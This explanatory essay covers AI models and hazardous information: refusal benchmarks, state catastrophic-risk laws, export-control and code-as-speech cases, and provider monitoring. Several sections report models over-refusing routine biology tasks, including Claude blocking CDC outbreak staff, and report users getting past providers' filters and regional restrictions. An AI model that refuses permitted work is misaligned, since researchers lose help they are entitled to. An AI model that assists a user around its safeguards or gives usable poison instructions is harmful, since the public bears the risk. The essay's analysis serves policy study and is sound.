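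Actual attacks are too rare to provide much evidence. One commenter on the LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047*, about a 2024 California bill, wasn't sure that a layperson had ever carried out a large-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack without experts' active help. If the starting number is close to zero, serious attempts could triple without anyone noticing for years. The argument's second step may be right, but its defenders are relying on an assumption as much as its critics are.

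### What refusals cost honest users

The evidence that refusals burden honest users is much better. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, wrote 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. They tested models from four companies in 16 configurations, each combining a model with the software it runs in. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

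One routine task was to design peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, that attach to a cobra toxin. This resembles developing an antivenom, but the word "toxin" alone could trigger a refusal. One hazardous task, by contrast, was to give advice on producing a protein described in an attached file. Only someone who examined the file would learn that the protein was dangerous.

Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model started to reason. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), so strictness stopped some dangerous requests. But Wintermute and colleagues think both kinds of refusal were mostly reactions to wording. They also warn that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that a cautious developer could reasonably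 refuse some of them.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three, which asked for nearly the same work on a harmless target, a borderline one and a dual-use one. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models. The company behind a model predicted its refusal rate much better than its country of origin did, and Anthropic's models were especially likely to refuse.

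Models that refused more often weren't necessarily better at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability with Youden's J, a score that is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, such as one that refuses everything. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use prompts.

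Refusals are especially disruptive when a model works as an agent, because one refusal can end a whole project. If a research task has ten steps and the model has a 5% chance of refusing each one independently, it will finish the task only about 60% of the time.

The blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes asking several models how a common laboratory method removes human cells from patient samples, which makes it easier to identify an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. The comparison cost $4.59. It used a single question, written by the same biologist who marked the answers, so it is weak evidence of which model is best, but it does show how easily a user refused by one model can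 get an answer from another.

That supports the argument, because a person with bad intentions can switch models too. But it is also a reason to worry about the other models, not only a reason to stop refusing. If every company answered because its competitors did, none would have to consider whether their models together had made the information easier to get.

None of these studies measures how much research was delayed or abandoned, or shows that fewer refusals are the only solution. *BioTIER* (2026) describes developers as either refusing broad categories of biology or answering much more freely. Filters based on a request's biological content instead of its wording might do better than both approaches. Verifying users could also give scientists access to answers without giving everyone the same access.

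Even a heavy burden on honest users doesn't prove that a model should answer. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against its marginal risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter wrongly blocks 10,000 requests a year and each one costs a researcher $50 of time, or $500,000 in total. The filter is worth keeping if it lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a million, which prevents $1 million of expected damage, but not if it lowers the chance by one in ten million, which prevents only $100,000. Nobody can currently estimate that chance to within a factor of ten, which is largely why people who agree about the burden still disagree about what to do.

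### How the argument entered the law

Three US states have adopted a version of the argument in their AI safety laws. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks from their most powerful models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A model could do so, for example, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

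The definition then leaves out risk from what a model tells people "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", unless the other source is also a foundation model. All the chatbots discussed here are foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on a broad set of data.

The exclusion narrows what companies have to assess and report. For example, a developer could reasonably leave out the risk that its model will repeat a paragraph from a textbook. Companies can still have their models refuse any request.

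California's legislators seem to have added the exclusion as a political concession. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists it among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes included dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that legislators had studied the added risk and found it small.

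California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, instead excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the expensive models it covered. The test therefore depended at least partly on the reader's abilities. If an ordinary person couldn't have found or followed the information without the model, the developer might have been responsible for the harm.

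People disagreed about how far this applied. The LessWrong post argued that a model that halved a terrorist's costs probably wouldn't count, because a determined terrorist would pay double, but that a hundredfold cut probably would. One commenter objected that a brilliant YouTube teacher of bioengineering wouldn't be liable if a viewer built a weapon, so the developer of an equally good model shouldn't be either. Another replied that a model is more like a private tutor, and that investigators would ask whether a tutor who had coached an attacker was an accomplice. The tutor is the better comparison, because a model can also respond when someone's attempt fails, which a video can't do.

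SB 53 drops SB 1047's reference to an ordinary person, but it is stricter about what counts as another source. Under SB 1047, a developer could have pointed to a smaller model that gave the same answer. SB 53 excludes every foundation model as a source, so a company can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot would have given it too.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same exclusion, word for word. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, then negotiated a compromise that used much of the California wording. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that Hochul has signed the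 act and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois used the same words in a bill published by its General Assembly. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law contains the exclusion and takes effect on the same day as New York's.

### A synthesis of twenty papers

Neither California's law nor New York's defines "substantially similar form". The phrase is easy to apply when a model repeats a page from a website, but much harder to apply when a model combines twenty public papers into one guide.

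Watch repair can serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous information. Suppose a model combines twenty articles about an old watch movement into one set of step-by-step instructions, with modern substitutes for discontinued oils. A developer could trace every statement in the guide to one of the articles and conclude that all of it was already public. A critic could answer that no public document resembles the guide, and that the watch's owner would have needed weeks to produce it.

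I find the critic's reading more convincing. If only the content mattered, the legislature could have stopped at "publicly accessible" without adding the words about form. The exclusion also refers to "a source", but courts often read a singular noun as including the plural, so that word can't settle the question. And the law concerns expert-level assistance, much of which is knowing which pieces of information belong together.

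Older disputes about compilations support both sides. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated a summary of a man's criminal record as very different from the same entries scattered across courthouses. The 1992 argument against classifying compilations was that unclassified pieces generally stay unclassified when combined. Both disputes concerned government records, so neither is a guide to how a court should read these laws.

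The critic's reading has some odd results. Whether the model's guide falls within the exclusion might depend on whether a scientist had already published a review of the same twenty papers. A user could also post the guide on a website. The next time the model gave the same answer, a developer could cite that website as a public source, because the exclusion doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

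Smaller changes are also hard to classify. An English translation of a French service sheet has the same content, and free software could have produced it. An explanation of how to let down the mainspring adds only two sentences, but a beginner may be unable to do the repair safely without them. A test based on similarity would treat both as minor changes. Testing accessibility instead would mean measuring how much time and skill the answer saved a particular kind of reader, which is closer to what matters but much harder to do.

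The exclusion also covers only risk from information. A model that works out why someone's last attempt failed, or carries out part of the work as an agent, arguably provides more than information, even if every fact it uses has been published.

Developers will decide these questions first, because they write their own safety frameworks. According to the California committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. One company could therefore treat the twenty-paper guide as public information while another treats it as a catastrophic risk to assess.

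## Printed pages and digital files: why they have been controlled differently

State laws that exempt information available in a "substantially similar form" are based on the assumption that form can matter as well as content. American officials made the same assumption in 1994, when they let anyone export a book of encryption code but restricted a floppy disk containing the same code.

Digital files also differ in how much control the supplier keeps. A free-standing file, such as a PDF on a laptop, keeps working without any contact with its supplier, but a file tied to its seller, such as a Kindle book, normally opens only on devices or apps the seller controls.

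| | Printed book | Free-standing file | File tied to its seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Printing and postage, or an hour at a photocopier | Almost nothing | Almost nothing for the seller, but the buyer usually can't make one |
| Speed of spread | Days or weeks | Minutes, to anyone | Minutes, to the seller's customers |
| Searching | An index, if it has one | Any word, in seconds | Any word, in the seller's app |
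| Recall | One copy at a time, with each owner's help | Practically impossible once people have shared it | The seller can delete it from every connected device |
| Can a machine run it? | Only after someone types or scans it in | Yes, if it holds a program or a machine-ready design | Only if the seller's device allows it |

A file that a machine can run can require less skill from its user than a printed page. In watch repair, for example, a printed drawing of a winding stem helps a person who owns a lathe and knows how to use it. Someone with a file for a computer-controlled lathe still has to load the metal and press start, but doesn't have to understand the drawing.

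### Amazon takes back *1984*

In July 2009, Kindle owners discovered that Amazon had deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* that they had paid for. Amazon said a third party had added the books to the Kindle store without owning the rights (Italie, 2009, *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle*). Amazon refunded the price, which was 99 cents according to ABA Journal's *'Big Brother' Amazon Deleted Orwell E-Books, Some Say; Lawyer Threatens Suit*.

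Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old reading *1984* for a summer assignment, lost his notes along with the book. "They didn't just take a book back, they stole my work," he said in a news story excerpted in Issuepedia's *Amazon Erases Orwell Books From Kindle* (2009). He sued, and Amazon settled that autumn, promising not to delete books from American customers' Kindles except in a few situations, such as a refund or a court order.

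Amazon didn't need anyone's cooperation to delete *1984* from its customers' devices, whereas the US government did need cooperation to withdraw its water-supply CD-ROM. The EFF, a digital-rights group, blamed an arrangement in which one company sells both the books and the reading device, locks the books to that device and can delete them remotely. But Amazon could delete only the copies it still controlled. Paperbacks were unaffected, and a reader who had managed to copy the text into an ordinary file would have kept it.

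### The book and the disk

In the early 1990s the United States controlled exports of encryption software under the same law as tanks and body armour. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, and American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether the export controls applied to *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part of the book was source code, the form of a program that people write and read and that a computer must translate before running. The department replied in March that the book was outside its control. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department classified it as a "defense article". It rejected his last appeal in June 1995 (State Department, 1995).

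Karn went to court. According to his *Amended Complaint*, the code filled pages 456 to 570 of the book, and foreign internet sites already offered copies of several of the programs. The government's lawyers accepted that someone could eventually use the printed code to encrypt messages, but argued that a disk made this materially easier and more reliable. They added that unlimited export of a ready-made product would do far more damage than some code on the internet. Karn's lawyers answered that nobody had proved the disk was easier to use, and that the book's explanations were more helpful than the code alone. They also objected that the government claimed the power to stop the book too and had allowed it only as a favour.

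Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, ruled for the government on every claim. Congress had barred judges from reviewing which items the government put on its weapons list, so only constitutional questions remained. On free speech, he applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about draft-card burning. Under that test, a law that restricts speech only as a side effect can stand if it serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts speech no more than necessary. Richey found that the disk rule passed because officials were worried about what people could do with the disk, not about any opinion in the code. He decided this without a trial, so the government never had to show how much practical difference the disk made.

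At the end of 1996, while Karn was appealing, the Clinton administration moved export controls on civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. The department's new regulations exempted printed encryption source code but still controlled the same code in electronic form. Officials recognized the weakness in this distinction and reserved the option of controlling printed code that a scanner could read.

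Supporters of PGP, a free program for encrypting email, soon exploited the difference in how printed pages and digital files were controlled. Its author, Philip Zimmermann, was under criminal investigation for about three years after the program spread abroad. In 1995 MIT Press published the PGP source code as a book. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed a newer version in a dozen volumes, totaling more than 6,000 pages, and legally exported the books. About 70 volunteers in Europe spent more than 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors, then put the program online.

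If it takes F hours to turn a book into a working file and N people then use that file, the average labour per user is:

labour per user = F ÷ N

If F is 1,000 hours, a person working alone would need about six months of full-time work. Divided among 100,000 users, the same work comes to 36 seconds each. The government was right that paper slowed down an individual, but once one group had finished the scanning, paper no longer slowed down everyone else.

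### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, had more success than Karn. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Patel (1996) held that making him get a licence first was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking). After regulation moved to the Commerce Department, Patel ruled against the new rules too, partly because they singled out encryption software. She also thought it irrational to treat the same material differently depending on whether it was on paper.

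An appeals court agreed with her in 1999 by two votes to one. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas and check each other's work, as the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, recounted in 2026. The dissenting judge called encryption code a building tool. The 1999 court later withdrew its decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but they never did.

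Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption code on his website to show how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but would need one for an electronic version containing the code. In 2000 an appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The code's function would matter later, when a judge decided whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict it.

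The court sent Junger's case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. By then the government had relaxed the rules enough for people to post public source code online without waiting for a licence. No appeals court made a lasting ruling on whether officials could treat a disk more strictly than a book.

### From DVDs to gun files

The next dispute concerned DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted it online, and a 1998 copyright law banned the distribution of such tools. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld the ban, because the law applied to what DeCSS did rather than what it expressed. The judges contrasted code with a recipe, which produces nothing until someone understands and follows it. A program could unlock a film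 after one click, and the user could then send the film around the world.

The Corley decision depended heavily on who was meant to receive the code. In the Third Circuit's summary, the judges in Corley thought instructions to a computer were never protected speech, a program's communication with its user sometimes was, and code shared between programmers presumably was. A brief human action, such as clicking a button, didn't turn a working program into protected speech.

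Design files for 3D printers are harder to classify because they are neither recipes nor ordinary programs. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, began putting files for printable guns online in 2012. In 2013 the State Department ordered it to take them down under the same law that had covered Karn's disk. The company sued and lost its first appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*. The federal government settled in 2018.

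New Jersey responded by making it a serious crime to send people in the state digital instructions that someone could use to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The law, which *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) reproduces, still allows manufacturers registered or licensed by the state to receive these files. Federal export rules adopted in 2020 also focus on usability, controlling gun files posted online only if they are ready to load into a machine.

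Defense Distributed challenged New Jersey's law and lost on 12 February 2026. The Third Circuit held unanimously that the First Amendment can cover code, but that judges can't assume it does, because some code only performs a function. Judges should consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates, if anything. The court borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of kicking someone in the shins, which communicates an idea but isn't a constitutional right.

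The company lost because its complaint listed many types of file without explaining which ones could program a printer or what ideas they conveyed. The court therefore never decided whether New Jersey's law is constitutional, so Everytown Law, a group that favours gun control, overstated the ruling in the title *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, if they can persuade judges that it is expressive.

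Blackman and Flores, lawyers for the company, have asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. They argue that a file's function should matter only after a court has accepted that the First Amendment applies, as in Junger's case. The sequence matters because, under the Third Circuit's approach, a publisher first has to show that its code is expressive. If it fails, the government doesn't have to justify the restriction under the First Amendment. The lawyers also say that the files do nothing by themselves, because making a gun from them takes further software, materials and human judgement. Two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted its test.

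New Jersey first waived its right to respond to the petition, but the justices asked for a response. The state filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices have not yet decided whether to hear the case.

### Instructions in print

American courts have usually been reluctant to restrict printed instructions, but they have done it. In March 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had used public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government argued that it could censor even public facts if putting them together would cause grave and immediate harm. The judge thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, although he didn't think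 it was a do-it-yourself guide.

The order lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which another amateur researcher gave much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

*Rice v. Paladin* (1997) was about harm that had already happened. Paladin Press had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and in 1993 a man who followed much of its advice murdered three people in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued, and an appeals court let the case go to trial, ruling that the First Amendment doesn't protect a publisher who deliberately helps people commit murder. Paladin had made that ruling unusually easy to reach by conceding, for the sake of its legal argument, that it intended criminals to use the book. It settled in 1999 and stopped selling *Hit Man*, but the text later appeared online.

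In April 1997 the US Justice Department reported to Congress that anyone could easily get bombmaking instructions from bookshops, libraries and the internet. The department concluded that the First Amendment would probably prevent a general ban on publishing them, but that Congress could punish people who spread them to help a crime, or who gave them to someone they knew was planning one.

Congress largely followed this advice in 1999. The resulting law, 18 USC 842(p), covers information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction and carries a sentence of up to 20 years. It applies equally to a book, a website and a private lesson. A person breaks it by teaching or distributing the information with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence, or by giving it to a particular person knowing that they intend to use it that way.

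British law puts more of the burden on the reader. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, and since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the reader planned anything, but a person with a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, has a defence. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest court, limited the offence to information that by its nature gives practical help to terrorists, which excludes something like a train timetable, even if a terrorist might use one.

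### What the old tests mean for models

Most of the cases about code depended on whether it could be used directly. A model's explanation of how a lathe works resembles a page in a manual, while a program it writes for a computer-controlled lathe resembles Karn's disk. An agent that also operates the lathe goes further than either. The same conversation can include all three, so a court could hardly give one answer for everything a model produces.

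Models also make it much easier to turn readable text into working software. The PGP volunteers needed 1,000 hours to convert their books. A current model could read photographs of the 115 pages in Karn's case and return the code as files, probably within minutes, though somebody would still have to test them. It can also often write a program from a description in ordinary English. A rule that relies on this conversion being laborious will therefore protect less and less.

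Even prose can work like a tool. The Third Circuit drew on a 1991 case in which two people who became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms couldn't hold its publisher liable. The judges in that case saw the book as expressing ideas, whereas a pilot's chart is more like a compass. The legal scholar Robert Post explains the difference by saying that readers are invited to depend on a chart. Someone who asks a model which way round to fit a spring wants an answer they can depend on in the same way, while someone who asks why watchmakers stopped using a certain design probably wants ideas to think about.

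A model's weights (its trained parameters) are harder to fit into these categories. They are a list of numbers that nobody can read as text, and developers make them to be run on a computer, which would count against protecting them under the Third Circuit's test. But they usually produce text for people to read, and researchers also publish weights for other researchers to study, which resembles the sharing between programmers that Corley's judges presumed was protected. A developer would have a better chance of protection under the approach in Junger's case.

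The intent requirement in the American laws on instructions would protect most AI companies, because they don't want their models to help murderers. The test of knowledge is harder to apply. A bookseller rarely learns what a customer is planning, but a user may tell a model outright, and it is unclear whether a company "knows" something that its software has processed but no employee has read. The question doesn't arise in the same way for someone who publishes a model's weights, because they never see the later conversations.

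In Britain, a user who asks a model for practical terrorist information and saves the answer could be making a record under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000. The offence is hard to apply to the model's weights, because nobody can read the information in them without running the model and asking the right question.

The argument that information is already public has helped publishers less than one might expect. Karn lost even though the same code was in a book that anyone could export. Morland was stopped from publishing for six months because he had combined his material, even though much of it was public. A model that merges many papers into a single guide does something similar. In Morland's case, the argument became decisive only after a newspaper printed the combined information, when stopping the magazine would have achieved almost nothing. Soon after a model's weights were released,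 stopping their distribution would also achieve almost nothing.

Ease of copying raises the most concern for model weights. At 100 megabits a second, a 500-gigabyte model takes about 11 hours to download. That is slower than buying an e-book, but everyone who downloads the model has a perfect copy that the developer can't delete. A hosted model's answer goes to only one user at first, but if that user saves it, it becomes an ordinary file that the provider can't recall, just as Paladin couldn't recall the online copies of *Hit Man*.

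### Is a model's answer speech?

The best-known case on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking with a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

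Defamation cases have gone ahead without settling the question either. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over false statements by ChatGPT and lost. The court applied ordinary defamation law, much as it would have to a publisher. In July 2026, a court refused to dismiss a similar suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

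Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, gives two reasons for protecting AI output. People have a right to receive information whatever its source, and developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design safeguards. The free-speech group FIRE warns in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection the government would have almost unlimited power over what models may tell people. Garcia argued that output isn't speech unless it reflects a human's intent to communicate. She cited a case about Blackie, a supposedly talking cat, in which the judges held that a cat has no right to free speech, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*.

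For dangerous technical answers, Barthold's stronger argument is the right to receive information. It doesn't require the model to have intentions, so Blackie doesn't undermine it. The argument from developers' choices is weaker here because a developer may have tried hard to prevent the answer in dispute, but it does support a company's freedom to refuse.

First Amendment protection wouldn't make every answer lawful. Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that courts could still punish output in categories the amendment doesn't protect, and the reasoning in *Rice* would presumably still apply to deliberate help with a crime. Protection would mainly constrain the government. A law requiring people to get a licence before asking a model certain questions would face a much harder test if the answers were protected speech. A company that voluntarily set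 the same condition generally wouldn't face that test, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private businesses.

Lawsuits could still push companies towards such conditions. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* predicts that broad liability for harmful advice would lead developers to restrict some of the information users find most useful.

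A widow's lawsuit against OpenAI may test this. She says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. She told a federal court in October 2026 that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Rice* is an obvious precedent, but Paladin had conceded that it meant to help criminals, and OpenAI is unlikely to concede the same.

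## A hosted model as a single point of access

A company can refuse to answer a question without waiting for a court to decide whether the answer would be speech. A company whose model runs only on its own computers can also do several things that a publisher can't, and that a search company can do only in part.

| Power | Publisher | Search company | Provider of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
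| See what someone is trying to do | Almost never | Search terms and clicks | The whole conversation, unless it has agreed not to keep it |
| Answer one person and refuse another | Only at the point of sale | Seldom, mostly by age or country | Request by request |
| Change the answer for everyone | In the next printing | It can hide a page but not alter it | Within hours |
| Close an account | No | Yes, but most searches need no account | Yes, though the person may open another |
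| Alert the authorities | Only if it happens to learn of a plan | Yes, with little context | Yes, with the conversation as evidence |

Seeing the whole conversation helps most when each request looks innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone in Russia, apparently a procurement manager, who asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request was mundane, but together they showed an effort to get around European trade controls.

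A provider can also withdraw a whole model. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government made it unavailable three days later. When Amazon deleted *1984* from its customers' Kindles, paperback copies still existed, but nobody outside Anthropic had a copy of Fable 5.

Closing an account stops future help but can't undo help already given. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write software for guided weapons, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

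### Structured access

The case for using these powers as a safety measure comes largely from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Under structured access, a developer lets people use an AI system without giving them a copy. A model's file is both information that people can copy and a tool that a computer can run. A provider can let people use the tool while keeping the information to itself.

Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information works badly for practical know-how, because any amount of detail that is enough for good uses is also enough for bad ones. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they feared would be offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but people who found a substitute online had a complete chatbot.

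Structured access needs controls on use, which determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could vet its users instead of removing medical text from the training data. Structured access also needs controls on modification and copying, because someone with their own version of the model can ignore the rules on use.

Shevlane's distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because the model's output is itself information. A user who never sees the model's parameters can still get instructions from it and post them online. Structured access therefore protects the model better than it protects the information in its output. But the provider can still decide whether to provide information for each person and each request, which an author can't do once a book is on sale.

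A provider can also loosen its rules. OpenAI gave only approved users access to GPT-3, Shevlane's main example, and wanted to stop developers from building open-ended chatbots with it. In November 2022, OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons. Specialists later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that employees thought high-school biology students could have followed some of the answers.

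OpenAI could identify these users, which a bookseller could hardly have done. But in at least some cases the model had already given the answer, so the company's records helped it find the person but didn't prevent the harm they might do. Roughly 700 million people used ChatGPT each week in August 2025, so hundreds of people would be fewer than two in every million. That figure leaves out anyone OpenAI failed to notice, and it doesn't show how many of those it did notice were curious, testing the model or writing a novel.

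OpenAI closed the accounts but didn't tell the authorities, and US law didn't require it to. The company says it refers requests to law enforcement when it considers them a credible danger. The company therefore decides what is credible, and nobody outside it can check those decisions.

Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian article on the same investigation, describes a user who got detailed instructions for making a poison and then said they wanted to kill their parents. The article doesn't name the chatbot or report what its provider did next. A threat like that is a good reason to call the police, and a search engine would probably never have received it. In May 2026 Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill that would require AI companies to report evidence of dangerous threats.

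Critics also questioned OpenAI's motives. The Decoder reports that the company rated GPT-5 high-risk internally in summer 2025, then lowered the rating that autumn even though employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

The original "High" rating was weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. OpenAI explained in its safety documentation that it had applied the rating to GPT-5's reasoning version as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Lowering the rating could have been a reasonable response to new evidence or a concession to commercial pressure. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company controls the model and most of the evidence about it.

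The executives' concern about refusals was at least realistic. Digi.no reports that Claude hindered staff at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were tracing a virus outbreak on a cruise ship, by refusing to answer questions containing the word "pathogen". Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots, though a book can't answer follow-up questions.

### Five research projects

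The five biology cases in Anthropic's September report involve less conspicuous requests from scientists who had evaded the company's regional restrictions. The third column of this table gives Anthropic's account.

| Research | What the filters did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a virus, at a military institute | Blocked the original requests | Editing of research documents, later on |
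| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Blocked such work on stronger models | Mostly clerical help from the two weakest models |
| How another family of viruses evades immunity | Let it through, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus | A full grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of animal venoms | Let most of it through | Help with the catalogue and with software for designing new molecules |
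| Redesigning toxins for a state programme | Let most of it through | Help with the research and its progress reports |

Anthropic designed the filters to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so they worked best on those and mostly didn't trigger for experts working on new toxins. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably detect an expert's intent, and that only users the company has vetted should get the most advanced biological help.

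The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters confined this person to weak models, which probably reduced the help available, though this is Anthropic's estimate of the effect of its own safeguard. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the progress reports vague about what the substances were. Anthropic later read those instructions in the conversation, which gave it evidence of the attempt at secrecy.

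Anthropic banned the accounts. In the first case, which involved an unauthorised platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude, it also passed its findings to other AI companies and to governments. The platform's operator was back within days. Its developer then routed biology questions to models that refused less often, with Claude writing much of the code.

News reports that Anthropic blocked every attempt in the first case are therefore true only of the original requests. Some of the platform's users also reached Claude through services that didn't retain conversations, which limited what Anthropic could see. OpenAI has also found that misuse is seldom limited to one platform. Even a whole conversation may show a provider only one part of a project.

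The cases are poor evidence of planned attacks. Anthropic acted despite its uncertainty because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In a month, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in activity linked to institutions of hostile states, and it describes most of them as ordinary civilian science. In both toxin cases, it enforced its rule about location, so a scientist doing the same work openly in a permitted country would presumably still have an account.

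One critic quoted by The National (2026) complained that Anthropic's claims couldn't be verified. Anthropic did not name the countries or institutions and withheld most of the technical details, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from an independent auditor. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted by Common Dreams, wants Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI instead of relying on companies to block them voluntarily.

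### When people can download a model

The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers, because it neither sees the conversations nor controls the copies. Companies that host open-weight models could monitor conversations, but a user who dislikes the monitoring can switch to another host or, with suitable hardware, run the model at home.

At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading hosted ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the average gap at about three months, using a combined score from many general benchmarks. Pearl guesses that an uncensored equivalent of a worrying 2026 model may be two years away. That is probably too long, given the measured gap, though a general score is only a rough guide to how well a model helps with dangerous work.

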